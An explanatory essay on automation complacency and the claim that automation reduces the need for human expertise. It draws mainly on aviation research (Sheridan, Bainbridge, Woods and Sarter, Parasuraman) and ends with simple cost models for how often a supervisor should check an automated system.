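# Automation complacency and the claim that automation reduces the need for human expertise

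## What it means to supervise an automated system

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, so that the person in charge misses its failures or notices them late. It is one of several ways automation can make people worse at overseeing it, and it bears on the common business expectation that an organisation that buys automation can spend less on human expertise. According to the National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter in a study of air traffic control, most of what researchers knew about these effects by the late 1990s came from aircraft cockpits, so the first case here is an airliner.

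### An airliner in cruise

At cruising altitude, an engaged autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. Both follow targets from the flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route. Two pilots sit at the controls, but neither is steering by hand.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, defines two pilot roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path. The "pilot monitoring" watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The FAA and the industry used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying", but a 2003 circular called for the newer term because it describes what the pilot does.

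The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) states that the pilot flying remains in control of the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. In cruise, the pilot exercises that control by choosing altitudes, speeds and autopilot modes. Hand-flying is different work. The FAA's example is a descending turn onto the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The pilot has to combine airspeed, altitude, bank and pitch with the distance from the beam and the rate of closing on it, while talking to the other pilot and to air traffic control.

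Automation removes most of the hand movements and much of the mental work of flying. But the crew also needs knowledge it would not need in a purely manual aircraft: which mode is active, what the aircraft will do next in that mode, and how a failed sensor might give the autopilot false data. Both pilots must also know the current and intended flight path at all times.

Flying by hand and supervising the automation differ most in how much practice pilots get. The FAA reports that, according to operational data, pilots on average fly by hand for only a small portion of total flight time, usually just takeoff and landing. Yet the FAA also expects them to be able to fly manually at any moment, for the whole flight if necessary. On a long cruise, a crew gets hours of practice at monitoring and programming the automation but almost none at the manual flying it would have to do if the autopilot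 quit.

### Supervisory control and its five tasks

The standard description of supervising an automated system, or supervisory control, comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) quotes his 1992 definition, in which one or more operators continually program a computer and receive information from it, and the computer connects to the process through its own sensors and effectors (the devices that act on the world). Sheridan's interest began with spaceflight, where signals from the ground can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft. Because controllers on Earth could not steer such a craft in real time, he proposed dividing control between them and the computers on board.

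The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguish a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop itself by measuring the effect of its own action and correcting it, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. The broad sense also includes computers that only process data for display, or that turn a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because everything they see or do passes through it.

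Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five tasks. The first is *planning*, which means deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. For example, an airline crew chooses a route, a cruising altitude and a point to begin the descent.

*Instructing the computer* means turning the plan into settings. The crew enters the route into the flight management system and selects an altitude. This requires care because the system will carry out a wrong entry as precisely as a right one. The FAA cites a 2015 document from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which pilots failed to notice 44 per cent of a sample of input and usage errors. The FAA does not give the size of the sample, so the figure is better evidence that such errors go unnoticed than of how often they do. A late change of runway may also force the crew to reprogram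 the system during final approach, which the National Research Council gives as an example of automation adding to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

*Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues. Pilots spend most of the cruise doing this. They compare the actual path with the intended one and read the mode annunciations, short labels on the display that show what the autopilot and autothrottle are doing. In rough air they may select a lower speed, and the automation continues at the new setting.

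*Intervening* means interrupting the automatic loop. If the aircraft begins a climb that nobody asked for, the pilot flying can restore the previous mode or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The FAA advises doing this before analyzing the fault. The moment when a person resumes control from the automation is called the takeover.

The last task, *learning*, means using experience to plan better. A crew that started one descent too late and had to rush it will program an earlier descent the next time.

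The supervisor repeats these tasks at different rates. Monitoring recurs at very short intervals, while learning informs planning only over long periods. After intervening, the supervisor usually instructs the computer again. Sheridan's later list, in *Automation*, adds diagnosing as a separate task between monitoring and intervening. The addition seems right, since a crew that has misread a fault may well choose the wrong remedy.

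Intervening and diagnosing are much rarer than monitoring, but they are harder. Bainbridge (1983) observed that the classic aim of automation is to replace human control, planning and problem solving, yet the classic design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automation may therefore expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, for example, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, but people must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

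### How much of the work the machine does

Automation is usually partial. The National Research Council defines it as a device or system that performs, partly or fully, a function that a human operator used to perform. The degree of automation is how much of the operator's work the system has taken over. It helps to split that work into four stages: sensing (gathering data), analysing (working out what the data mean), deciding (choosing a response) and acting (carrying it out).

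Machines have taken over these stages unevenly in air traffic control. Controllers or their assistants once wrote each flight's details on paper strips, but computers now gather most of that information. Conflict alerts do some of the analysis by warning of hazardous situations. TCAS, the aircraft's own collision-avoidance device, goes a stage further by detecting nearby traffic, working out whether a collision threatens and recommending a manoeuvre, which the pilot then flies. An autopilot holding an altitude covers all four stages, but its job is narrow because a person chose the altitude. Automation has gone further in missile defence. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) lists perception, decision-making, response selection and implementation as functions that earlier crews performed and machines now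 do.

Automated systems also differ in how much of a decision they leave to people. Sheridan's ten-level scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. The middle of the scale matters most for supervision. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. The small change from level five to level six means that the computer goes ahead when the supervisor is looking elsewhere, instead of doing nothing.

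The FAA is rightly wary of ranking cockpit automation on a single scale. A crew can switch the autopilot off and leave the autothrottle on, or do the reverse, and neither arrangement is clearly more automated. Degree of automation works best as a rough comparison between systems, with the stage stated wherever it matters.

### Situation awareness, and three ways to lose one's grip

To step in usefully, a supervisor has to know what is going on. This is usually called situation awareness, a term whose usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. As Hawley and colleagues report it, situation awareness has three parts: perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. If a crew's fuel gauges show one tank emptying faster than the other, seeing the difference is perception, recognising a leak rather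 than a harmless imbalance is comprehension, and working out that the aircraft will no longer reach its destination is projection. A crew can see the difference but fail to recognise the leak, in which case a clearer gauge may not help much.

Complacency, automation bias and deskilling can each spoil a supervisor's performance, and people often run them together.

Complacency concerns how often and how carefully the supervisor checks. A pilot who has watched an autopilot hold altitude on hundreds of flights stops looking at the altimeter for long stretches, and so notices late when the aircraft drifts. But infrequent checking is not always complacent, and Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators who distrust a sound system can spend too much time checking its lower-level functions. The pilot is complacent because they check less than the risk warrants. To show this, an investigator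 needs some idea of how much checking would have been right, a problem that experiments on monitoring have had to face.

Automation bias occurs when a supervisor follows an automated recommendation, or takes the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, without weighing the other available evidence. For example, a doctor might sign off a scan because the software marked nothing on it, although the patient's symptoms point to disease. She may make this mistake even after looking at the scan for long enough. The 2006 report by Hawley and colleagues describes the military equivalent as "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendation, and contrasts it with firing decisions that a crew reaches by conscious problem solving.

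Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill the person once had. A pilot may notice a failure at once, reject what the autopilot is doing and take over promptly, and still fly a ragged approach because he has hardly flown one by hand in months. His attention and his judgement were both good. (Someone who never formed the skill, because automation did the work during the learning years, has a different history but may look much the same at the takeover.)

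Writers do not always distinguish these terms. Hawley and colleagues, in their 2005 report, describe complacency as "unwarranted overtrust" and automation bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation", which gives the two terms nearly the same meaning. The National Research Council lists overtrust, decision biases, skill degradation and reduced situation awareness as separate drawbacks of automation. The distinction matters in practice because more hand-flying might help the pilot with the ragged approach, but there is no obvious reason why comparable practice would make the doctor question her software.

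### What an employer may mean by "less expertise"

The claim that automation reduces the need for expertise has at least three meanings.

An employer who says that automation reduces the need for human expertise may mean that it takes fewer people to do the work, such as when one controller handles traffic that used to occupy two. At the extreme, the job disappears. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to hold the doors, and few lifts now have an operator.

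A second meaning of the claim is that each person needs less training. An airline, for example, keeps two pilots on the flight deck and hires them from the same pool, but shortens the course or cuts the simulator sessions. In 1998, David Woods and Nadine Sarter called it a myth that automation lets organisations invest less in training. Hawley and colleagues likewise conclude that automation changes training requirements and often makes preparation for the job more demanding.

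The third is *a lower entry standard*, where the employer hires people with fewer qualifications or less experience and relies on the automation to compensate.

Automation could let an employer hire fewer operators, train them for less time, or recruit people with less experience, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The National Research Council found that automation often does cut costs and certain kinds of error, as its buyers assume, but a lower total cost could come from any of the three or from savings on fuel. A finding that operators need longer training would not refute an employer who claimed only to need fewer of them. Reducing one requirement can also increase another. An airline that recruits beginners may have to train them for longer, and if a team shrinks from three people to two, each may have to know part of the third person's job.

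## Woods's case against cutting investment in expertise

The strongest argument that automation lets an organisation spend less on training is that machines take over the difficult work. Holding an airliner on an exact path in bad weather while keeping track of fuel, speed and position used to be the hard part of a pilot's job, and a flight management system now does most of it. On this argument, the pilot needs to know less, and an airline that trains its crews as thoroughly as before is paying for the same skill twice.

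### Why buyers and designers believe it

The claim that automation reduces the need for expertise is partly true. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, accept that the new technology has made flying more precise and efficient, although their subject is the trouble pilots have with it. They also found that pilots learned the basic operations fairly quickly, so a manager who judges by the basics will think the technology is easy to learn.

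Training is also expensive. AIN's *Cockpit automation is still very much a work in progress* (2008), an aviation trade-press article, reports that simulator time cost a few thousand dollars an hour and that some companies still regarded it as a luxury. The article also quotes the safety analyst Robert Breiling as saying that no business-aviation accident could be attributed directly to automation training or to errors in using automation, a claim that gives managers little reason to buy more simulator time.

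The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore tries to design the operator out. According to Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, this view gained force after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators found that operator errors had helped to cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. In aviation, accident analyses similarly find that breakdowns in human performance contribute to about 70 or 75 per cent of mishaps. Anyone who takes that figure to mean that people are the problem will expect automation to make flying both safer and cheaper.

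### The argument of the 1998 report

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a final report to NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) called it a myth that "as investment in automation increases, less investment is needed in human expertise". They first pointed to how much pilots have to learn. The flight management system they had studied offered at least five ways to change altitude, and a pilot has to know what each one does, when to choose it, how to switch from one to another and how to tell which is active.

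Some mode changes happen without a command. If a pilot sets too steep a climb in one mode, the system switches to another to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb may then change sharply. A pilot who doesn't notice the switch may commit a mode error, which is an action that suits one mode but is taken in another. The more modes a system has, and the more ways they interact, the more of these errors are possible.

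The pilot's job also changes, to what Woods and Sarter describe as "manager and anomaly handler". Handling an anomaly includes deciding whether to keep using the automation. They heard from training managers that the most important thing to learn is when to "click it off". Incident reports showed how pilots get this wrong. A pilot asked why he had not turned off a misbehaving system might answer that it was not doing what it was supposed to, so he had tried to make it do what he had programmed.

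A pilot can land on time on an ordinary flight without knowing half of the automation's modes, but this knowledge matters most on rare occasions. Woods and Sarter were concerned with "going sour" accidents, in which a minor, recoverable event becomes serious through a series of crew misjudgements and poor coordination with the automation. Trouble also increases the amount of information a crew has to handle, so a system that is awkward to instruct requires the most attention when the crew has the least to spare.

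Woods and Sarter attribute the small number of such accidents to the skill of crews, who usually make up for clumsy automation, and to the need for several things to go wrong together. This partly answers Breiling, but it makes their own position harder to test. Accidents would be rare if crews knew enough, but also if crews had dangerous gaps in their knowledge that circumstances seldom exposed. Telling these two possibilities apart requires examining what pilots know.

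Airlines feel financial pressure to shorten their training courses, or at least to match the length of a competitor's. Woods and Sarter therefore expected airlines to use better teaching methods to reach the same standard in less time instead of a higher standard in the same time. For example, if a better training device allowed an airline to teach in four days what used to take five, the airline could spend the fifth day on unusual failures, but they expected it to send the pilots back to work.

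Woods and his colleagues concluded that the aviation industry must invest more in expertise to improve safety. This does not quite follow from their point that automation creates new things to learn, because automation may also make enough old skills unnecessary to reduce the total people need to learn. Airline crews, however, still need most of the old skills as well as the new knowledge, because the FAA expects pilots to be able to fly by hand at any moment. The argument is much weaker for work in which people never have to take over from a failed machine.

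### The training double bind

Woods and Sarter said that an airline's training department is in a "training double bind" because it has more to teach and less time to teach it. They described two ways of coping.

Some airlines taught only a basic set of modes during transition training, the course that prepares a pilot for a new type of aircraft, and let pilots learn the rest on ordinary flights. The course therefore covered the parts that were easiest to learn, and pilots faced the complicated parts by themselves. Woods and Sarter thought this could work if the basic modes gave pilots a coherent foundation for the harder ones, and if the airline supported and checked their learning after the course. But different airlines chose different modes as "basic", which gave some reason to doubt that those modes provided such a foundation.

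The second condition can fail badly. A charter pilot told AIN that, for his training on one flight management system, a captain handed him a book and told him to stay in the aircraft until he knew the equipment thoroughly. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the human factors and training group of the pilots' union ALPA, recalled in the same article that ground schools had spent weeks on aircraft systems and little time on cockpit instrumentation. "We believed crews could pick up the automation operations out on the line," he said. In his account, people assumed that pilots would acquire the knowledge without dedicated training, not that they could do without it.

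The other way of coping was to teach recipes, which are fixed sequences of steps for standard tasks. Recipes are quick to teach and keep beginners from being overwhelmed. But a pilot who has learned only the steps has no basis for changing them when the situation differs from the one the recipe was written for. Instructors knew this, and Woods and Sarter report that they went beyond recipes as far as time and money allowed, especially by having crews practise whole flights in a simulator. Bainbridge had made the point more sharply about industrial plants, where procedures cannot cover every event. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

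Cutting training time does not always save money. Eric Norber of the Pan Am Academy, a flight school, told AIN that as many as half the pilots moving to electronic cockpits at regional airlines failed their training because they struggled with displays and flight management systems. Each failure left an airline short of a pilot. The academy focused its course on the automation and spent $2 million on two training devices without motion, when a full-motion simulator would have cost $10 million. Norber said none of the academy's graduates had since failed. He was selling the course, so his figures need independent support, but the example suggests that cheaper equipment can ease the double bind.

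Woods and Sarter also noticed that each part of the industry expected another to solve the problem. Trainers wanted designers to build systems that crews could learn in the time available, while designers wanted trainers to prepare crews for the systems as built. Better design is an alternative to more training, but an airline that has already bought its aircraft cannot wait for it.

Later speakers often credit the sentence about the myth to Woods alone. AIN does so, as does Sumwalt (2013) in *Human Factors Workshop*, a set of slides from his later career as a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. His next slide is about an accident to the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. It lists as contributing causes the captain's and staff captain's wrong inputs to the ship's integrated navigation system and the crew's inadequate training in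 such systems. The example supports the narrow point that a crew can have an advanced system without the knowledge to run it. It does not show that the ship's owner had cut training because it had bought the system, which is what the myth is about.

### What pilots knew about the flight management system

The strongest evidence for the 1998 argument comes from Sarter and Woods's own studies of pilots flying, or learning to fly, the Boeing 737-300. They published a survey and training observations in 1992 and a simulator study in 1994.

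For the survey, they sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (about 15 per cent). They asked the pilots to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them and to name any features they did not understand. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer made the aircraft drop at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

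Pilots reported confusion about how the system calculated and flew a vertical path in 38 cases, and mode changes they had not commanded in 28. Another 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected, largely because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. This is better described as a software management problem than as a lack of expertise. Pilots who had experienced problems were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is useful for identifying the kinds of trouble that occur but is a poor guide to their frequency.

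Sarter also watched ten crews during fifteen simulator sessions of their transition training. Difficulties with basic tasks, such as entering data in the right format, largely disappeared after the early sessions. Later mistakes concerned how the parts of the system worked together. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but then have difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted takeoff. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning that the person can recite the fact but does not use it when it matters.

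The simulator study tested this directly. Twenty airline pilots volunteered for a nominal payment. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in regular airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with electronic cockpits. The other six were about to finish their transition training. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods had designed the flight around the trouble spots from their earlier work. The pilots performed tasks and answered questions about what they would do or what they expected the system to do next.

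Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than fourteen showed gaps in their knowledge on seven of the less routine items. The clearest case was an abandoned takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle drives the throttles towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle when they described the procedure. One of the four who did thought it was simply standard practice and did not know what it prevented.

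Some of the pilots objected afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the throttles to advance would be ready to hold them. The pilots only described an abandoned takeoff, so the result is stronger evidence that they lacked knowledge than of what would have happened on a runway.

Sarter and Woods also asked pilots how they would disengage the mode that steers the aircraft down to the runway if a controller suddenly ordered a change of heading and altitude because of other traffic. Seven pilots knew no way to do it. Another seven gave at least one method that worked and at least one that did not, and in that situation they would have little time to find out which worked.

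The study also bears on the practice of leaving pilots to learn the harder modes on the line. Experience did teach pilots some things. Five of the six newcomers forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots, and the experienced pilots were better at choosing a mode to suit the altitude and the time available. But the groups showed major differences on only three of the tasks, though with six newcomers the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Still, it is not surprising that line flying teaches pilots only what comes up on the line. After the flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods, and the displays give them little help in discovering that their understanding of the system is wrong.

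These results undermine the inference that pilots know enough because daily operation goes smoothly, which is a large part of what makes the claim plausible. Sarter and Woods did not test pilots of older aircraft, so the study cannot show that the total amount a pilot must know had risen. They also did not vary the length of the training. A longer course might have closed the gaps, or it might only have taught more recipes. And because they chose situations that they expected to be difficult, the failure rates are of little use for judging an average flight.

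### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Woods and Sarter give less evidence for their claims about training budgets, which they based on conversations with training managers, instructors, pilots and others in the industry. They explain that many of the remarks they present are paraphrases, meant to convey the results of several studies from the point of view of the people involved. They do not say how many training managers they spoke to or at how many airlines, and they give no figures for the length of courses before and after automation. They write that people "seem to believe" that automation promises lower spending on expertise, but they offer no survey showing how many do.

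Such remarks help show how insiders see a problem. When a training manager admits to relying on recipes "much more than anyone likes", it is reasonable to believe that the practice exists and that the manager sees its limits. But a handful of conversations cannot establish how much courses had shrunk across the industry, or whether shorter courses led to more accidents. Training managers also benefit from larger training budgets, and a paraphrase reflects the researcher's choice of emphasis as well as the speaker's.

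Woods and Sarter had acknowledged this difficulty in *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). They and their coauthors wrote that nobody can study accidents as a disinterested observer, because researchers have goals that influence what they see, and they called themselves "participant observers". This admission is a good reason to look for support from people with different goals, though it does not discredit the interviews.

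A team assembled by the FAA reported in 1996 that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do and how it behaved. According to the journalist Learmount, the team also severely criticised pilots' training. These findings support Woods's case, but they are not independent of his and Sarter's work, because both were members of the team.

In a later statement printed in Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a working group of government and industry said that incident reports suggested crews were still having problems with the automation, despite a decade of major improvements in its design, in training and in everyday use. This supports Woods and Sarter's view that the difficulty is real and persistent. It gives less support to the view that more training would be enough, since training had already improved.

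### Two related arguments

Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion fifteen years earlier, though she was mainly concerned with the old skills that automation leaves unused, while Woods and Sarter were concerned with the new knowledge it requires. When an experienced operator adjusts an industrial process by hand, a few movements bring it smoothly to its new level, whereas a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may lose this skill and handle the process like a novice when the controller fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the process, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

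Diagnosis suffers in the same way. Bainbridge argued that people build up a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and that they will not understand or remember much classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also worried that the first automated plants gave a misleading impression, because former manual operators supervised them with skills that later recruits would not have. If she was right, an employer could cut training when it installed an automated system and see no harm for years.

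She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, and called this "perhaps the final irony." Operators at a plant whose alarms go off several times a day get practice as part of their normal work. If a plant needs their help only once in five years, they get almost none, and the employer has to provide it in some other way, which makes keeping an expert more expensive.

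Bainbridge's "may" is an important qualification, because she inferred the point from what was known about skill and memory and had not compared training costs across plants. She also recognised that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the automation can shut it down without anyone having to take over quickly, which is not possible for an aircraft in flight. She did not think training could cover everything, since instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, and she recommended teaching general strategies for these. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016, which is evidence that it influenced researchers but not that employers acted on it.

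The second argument is more general. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and Woods criticised what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. If this were true, an employer could update a training course just by removing the lessons on whatever the machine now does. Sarter and Woods had already listed what such a course would leave out. Somebody has to set up the automation, tell it what to do in a particular case, find the relevant data among many pages and keep track of what the system is doing. Automation also creates new ways to make mistakes.

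Bainbridge had raised a related objection to the "Fitts list", a method that assigns each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The method does not account for how the two will work together, or how the person will stay competent and motivated. These are good objections to the subtraction, but they do not settle its result. Some employers have counted all the new tasks and still found that the total had fallen.

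### The restatement of 2018

Twenty years after the NASA report, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues applied the argument to the buying of weapons and other military systems in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018). They named three mistaken beliefs: that automation reduces the number of people needed, that operators need less training and that it reduces errors. Their explanation is close to Woods and Sarter's. When automation takes over a job, operators have the new work of monitoring it and coordinating with it, and they need training to a high level of proficiency.

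The change of audience matters because an airline that misjudges its training needs can lengthen next year's course, but a military buyer may fix the number of operators and the length of their training when it orders a system, before anyone has used it in combat. John Hawley, one of the article's four authors, had studied the crews of the American Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Sarter was another, so the article is better read as a sign that the argument had spread to a new field than as independent confirmation of it.

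It also goes further than the 1998 report by including errors in the list. Taken literally, that is too strong, because automation can remove some kinds of error. But automation can also introduce others, such as mode errors, and a buyer who counts only the errors it removes will underestimate how much the crew has to learn.

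## Why people stop checking reliable automation

More knowledge might have helped the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study, most of whom left out a necessary step when they abandoned a takeoff. It would be much less help to a supervisor who knows exactly what a failure looks like but is not watching when one happens.

In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tried Autopilot, a system that steers the car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the email he wrote afterwards. Although he almost certainly knew his company's product well, he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

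### How checking declines

Complacency usually develops after automation has worked reliably. When Autopilot has kept a car in its lane for a hundred miles, the driver has evidence that it will do so for the next mile, and trusts it more. The driver also learns nothing new by checking a car that is holding its lane, and could be getting something else done, such as answering an email. So the driver looks at the road less often, and perhaps less carefully, since people can look at something without taking it in.

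When the system fails, a driver who looks up every two seconds can miss a drift out of the lane for two seconds at most, while one who looks up every ten seconds may travel 300 metres at 70 miles an hour before noticing it. If the car corrects itself before the driver looks up, the driver never learns that anything went wrong.

Most lapses of attention do no harm, which makes the habit hard to correct. A driver who ignores the road for ten seconds and finds the car still in its lane has some reason to do it again. Trust may also carry over from a different system. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to bring the same trust to other systems, including potentially less capable ones.

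### The 1993 experiment

Aviation incident reports used complacency as a category long before anyone had measured it in a laboratory. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 people and described the results as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments.

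Twenty-four adults worked on a computer that simulated three cockpit jobs side by side on one screen. They always did the first two by hand. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level. The third job was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges for any pointer that moved from its normal position, and the computer did much of this monitoring.

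Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant did not respond in time, the computer reset the gauge.

The participants first practised all three jobs by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

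Each person completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four half-hour sessions. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 per cent) for half the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. In both groups, the automation left an average of four and a half malfunctions per block for people to find, so the number of malfunctions alone could not explain any difference between the groups.

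The researchers based this comparison on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form reinforces the attitude. Automation that never changed should therefore make people complacent, while automation that kept changing should keep them open-minded about it.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed in all eleven later blocks. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block and averaged about 82 per cent, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low, averaging about 33 per cent. The variable-reliability group did not respond any more slowly, and the groups did not differ significantly on the tracking task.

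For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total failure. People who had worked with constant automation caught more of the faults than before, but still fewer than the other group, although both groups had performed equally well during the manual practice.

In the second experiment, people only had to monitor the gauges. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. This is strong evidence that competition for attention matters. If people had missed the faults only because gauges are dull to watch, removing the other two jobs should not have helped.

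Growing trust does not fully explain the results. People whose automation missed seven of sixteen faults did no better or worse than those whose automation missed two, even though there is little reason to trust a system that misses nearly half of all faults. The participants may not have known how unreliable it was, since a fault they overlooked disappeared after ten seconds under a green light. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference, because each of these subgroups had only six people if the groups were of equal size. The evidence better supports the view that automation with constant reliability led to poor monitoring, whether that reliability was high or low.

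Even the more reliable automation in this experiment failed twice every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance when automation is more than 99 per cent reliable. That seems likely, but the researchers had not tested it.

### Why experience does not prevent it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a model around attention. In their model, a person's tendency to become complacent depends partly on their attitudes and partly on how reliable and consistent the automation is. When other tasks compete for the person's attention, this tendency leads them to look at the automated task less often, or to look without properly processing what they see, so they lose some awareness of the situation.

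Whether this leads to an error depends on what the automation does next. The tendency grows stronger when the automation works correctly, because the person suffers no consequences, and weakens when the automation fails and the person notices. This could explain why the participants in the 1993 experiment did better after the automation stopped completely, when the failures became much harder to overlook.

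Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Their model suggests that this is because practice with reliable automation is mostly experience of it working. A pilot with 5,000 hours on an aircraft may have learned mainly that checking is unnecessary, unless the automation failed during some of those hours. Experts and novices are not necessarily equally complacent, however, and an expert who does look at the display may still understand it faster.

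They also argued that automation bias depends on some of the same attention processes as complacency. A doctor who accepts the software's reading of a scan may have looked at the scan without thinking much about it, just as a pilot may glance at an altimeter without registering the number. The same lapse of attention can therefore produce both complacency and automation bias.

A recent trial with doctors suggests the same is true of advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half of the physicians received on three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent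 for those who received sound advice, although both groups had taken a course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better with no AI. It is also unclear from the scores whether the physicians failed to check the advice or checked it and found it convincing. The researchers put errors into half of one group's cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a system that is seldom wrong. Physicians who see an error once a month might be less suspicious than those in the trial, but they would also have fewer errors to miss.

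### How much checking is enough?

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. In an invented example, a clerk supervises software that approves invoices. Checking an invoice takes £5 of the clerk's time, and a wrong payment costs £1,000. If the software gets one invoice in 100 wrong, leaving an invoice unchecked costs £10 on average, so the check is worth making. If the software improves to one mistake in 1,000, the average loss falls to £1, and checking every invoice wastes money.

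In general, a check that is certain to find the fault pays when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a failure, L is the loss if nobody catches it and c is the cost of the check. For the invoices, the break-even point is a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. If the loss stays the same, a rational supervisor checks less as the system becomes more reliable. But the size of the loss matters just as much. A glance at an altimeter costs almost nothing and a crash costs hundreds of lives, so the glance can pay even when failures are extremely rare.

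Pilots and drivers mostly have to decide how often to look. A simple model of this choice assumes that each look costs c, that failures happen λ times an hour, and that a failure costs h for each hour it goes unseen. Someone who looks every T hours spends c/T an hour on looking. A failure goes unseen for an average of half the interval, so delays cost λhT/2 an hour. The total cost is lowest when

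T = √(2c / λh)

If a supervisor loses 1 unit for each check and 50 units for each hour a failure goes unnoticed, and the system fails once in 100 hours, it is best to check every two hours. If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval increases to about 6.3 hours. The average failure will then go unnoticed for more than three hours, even though the supervisor is checking as often as they should.

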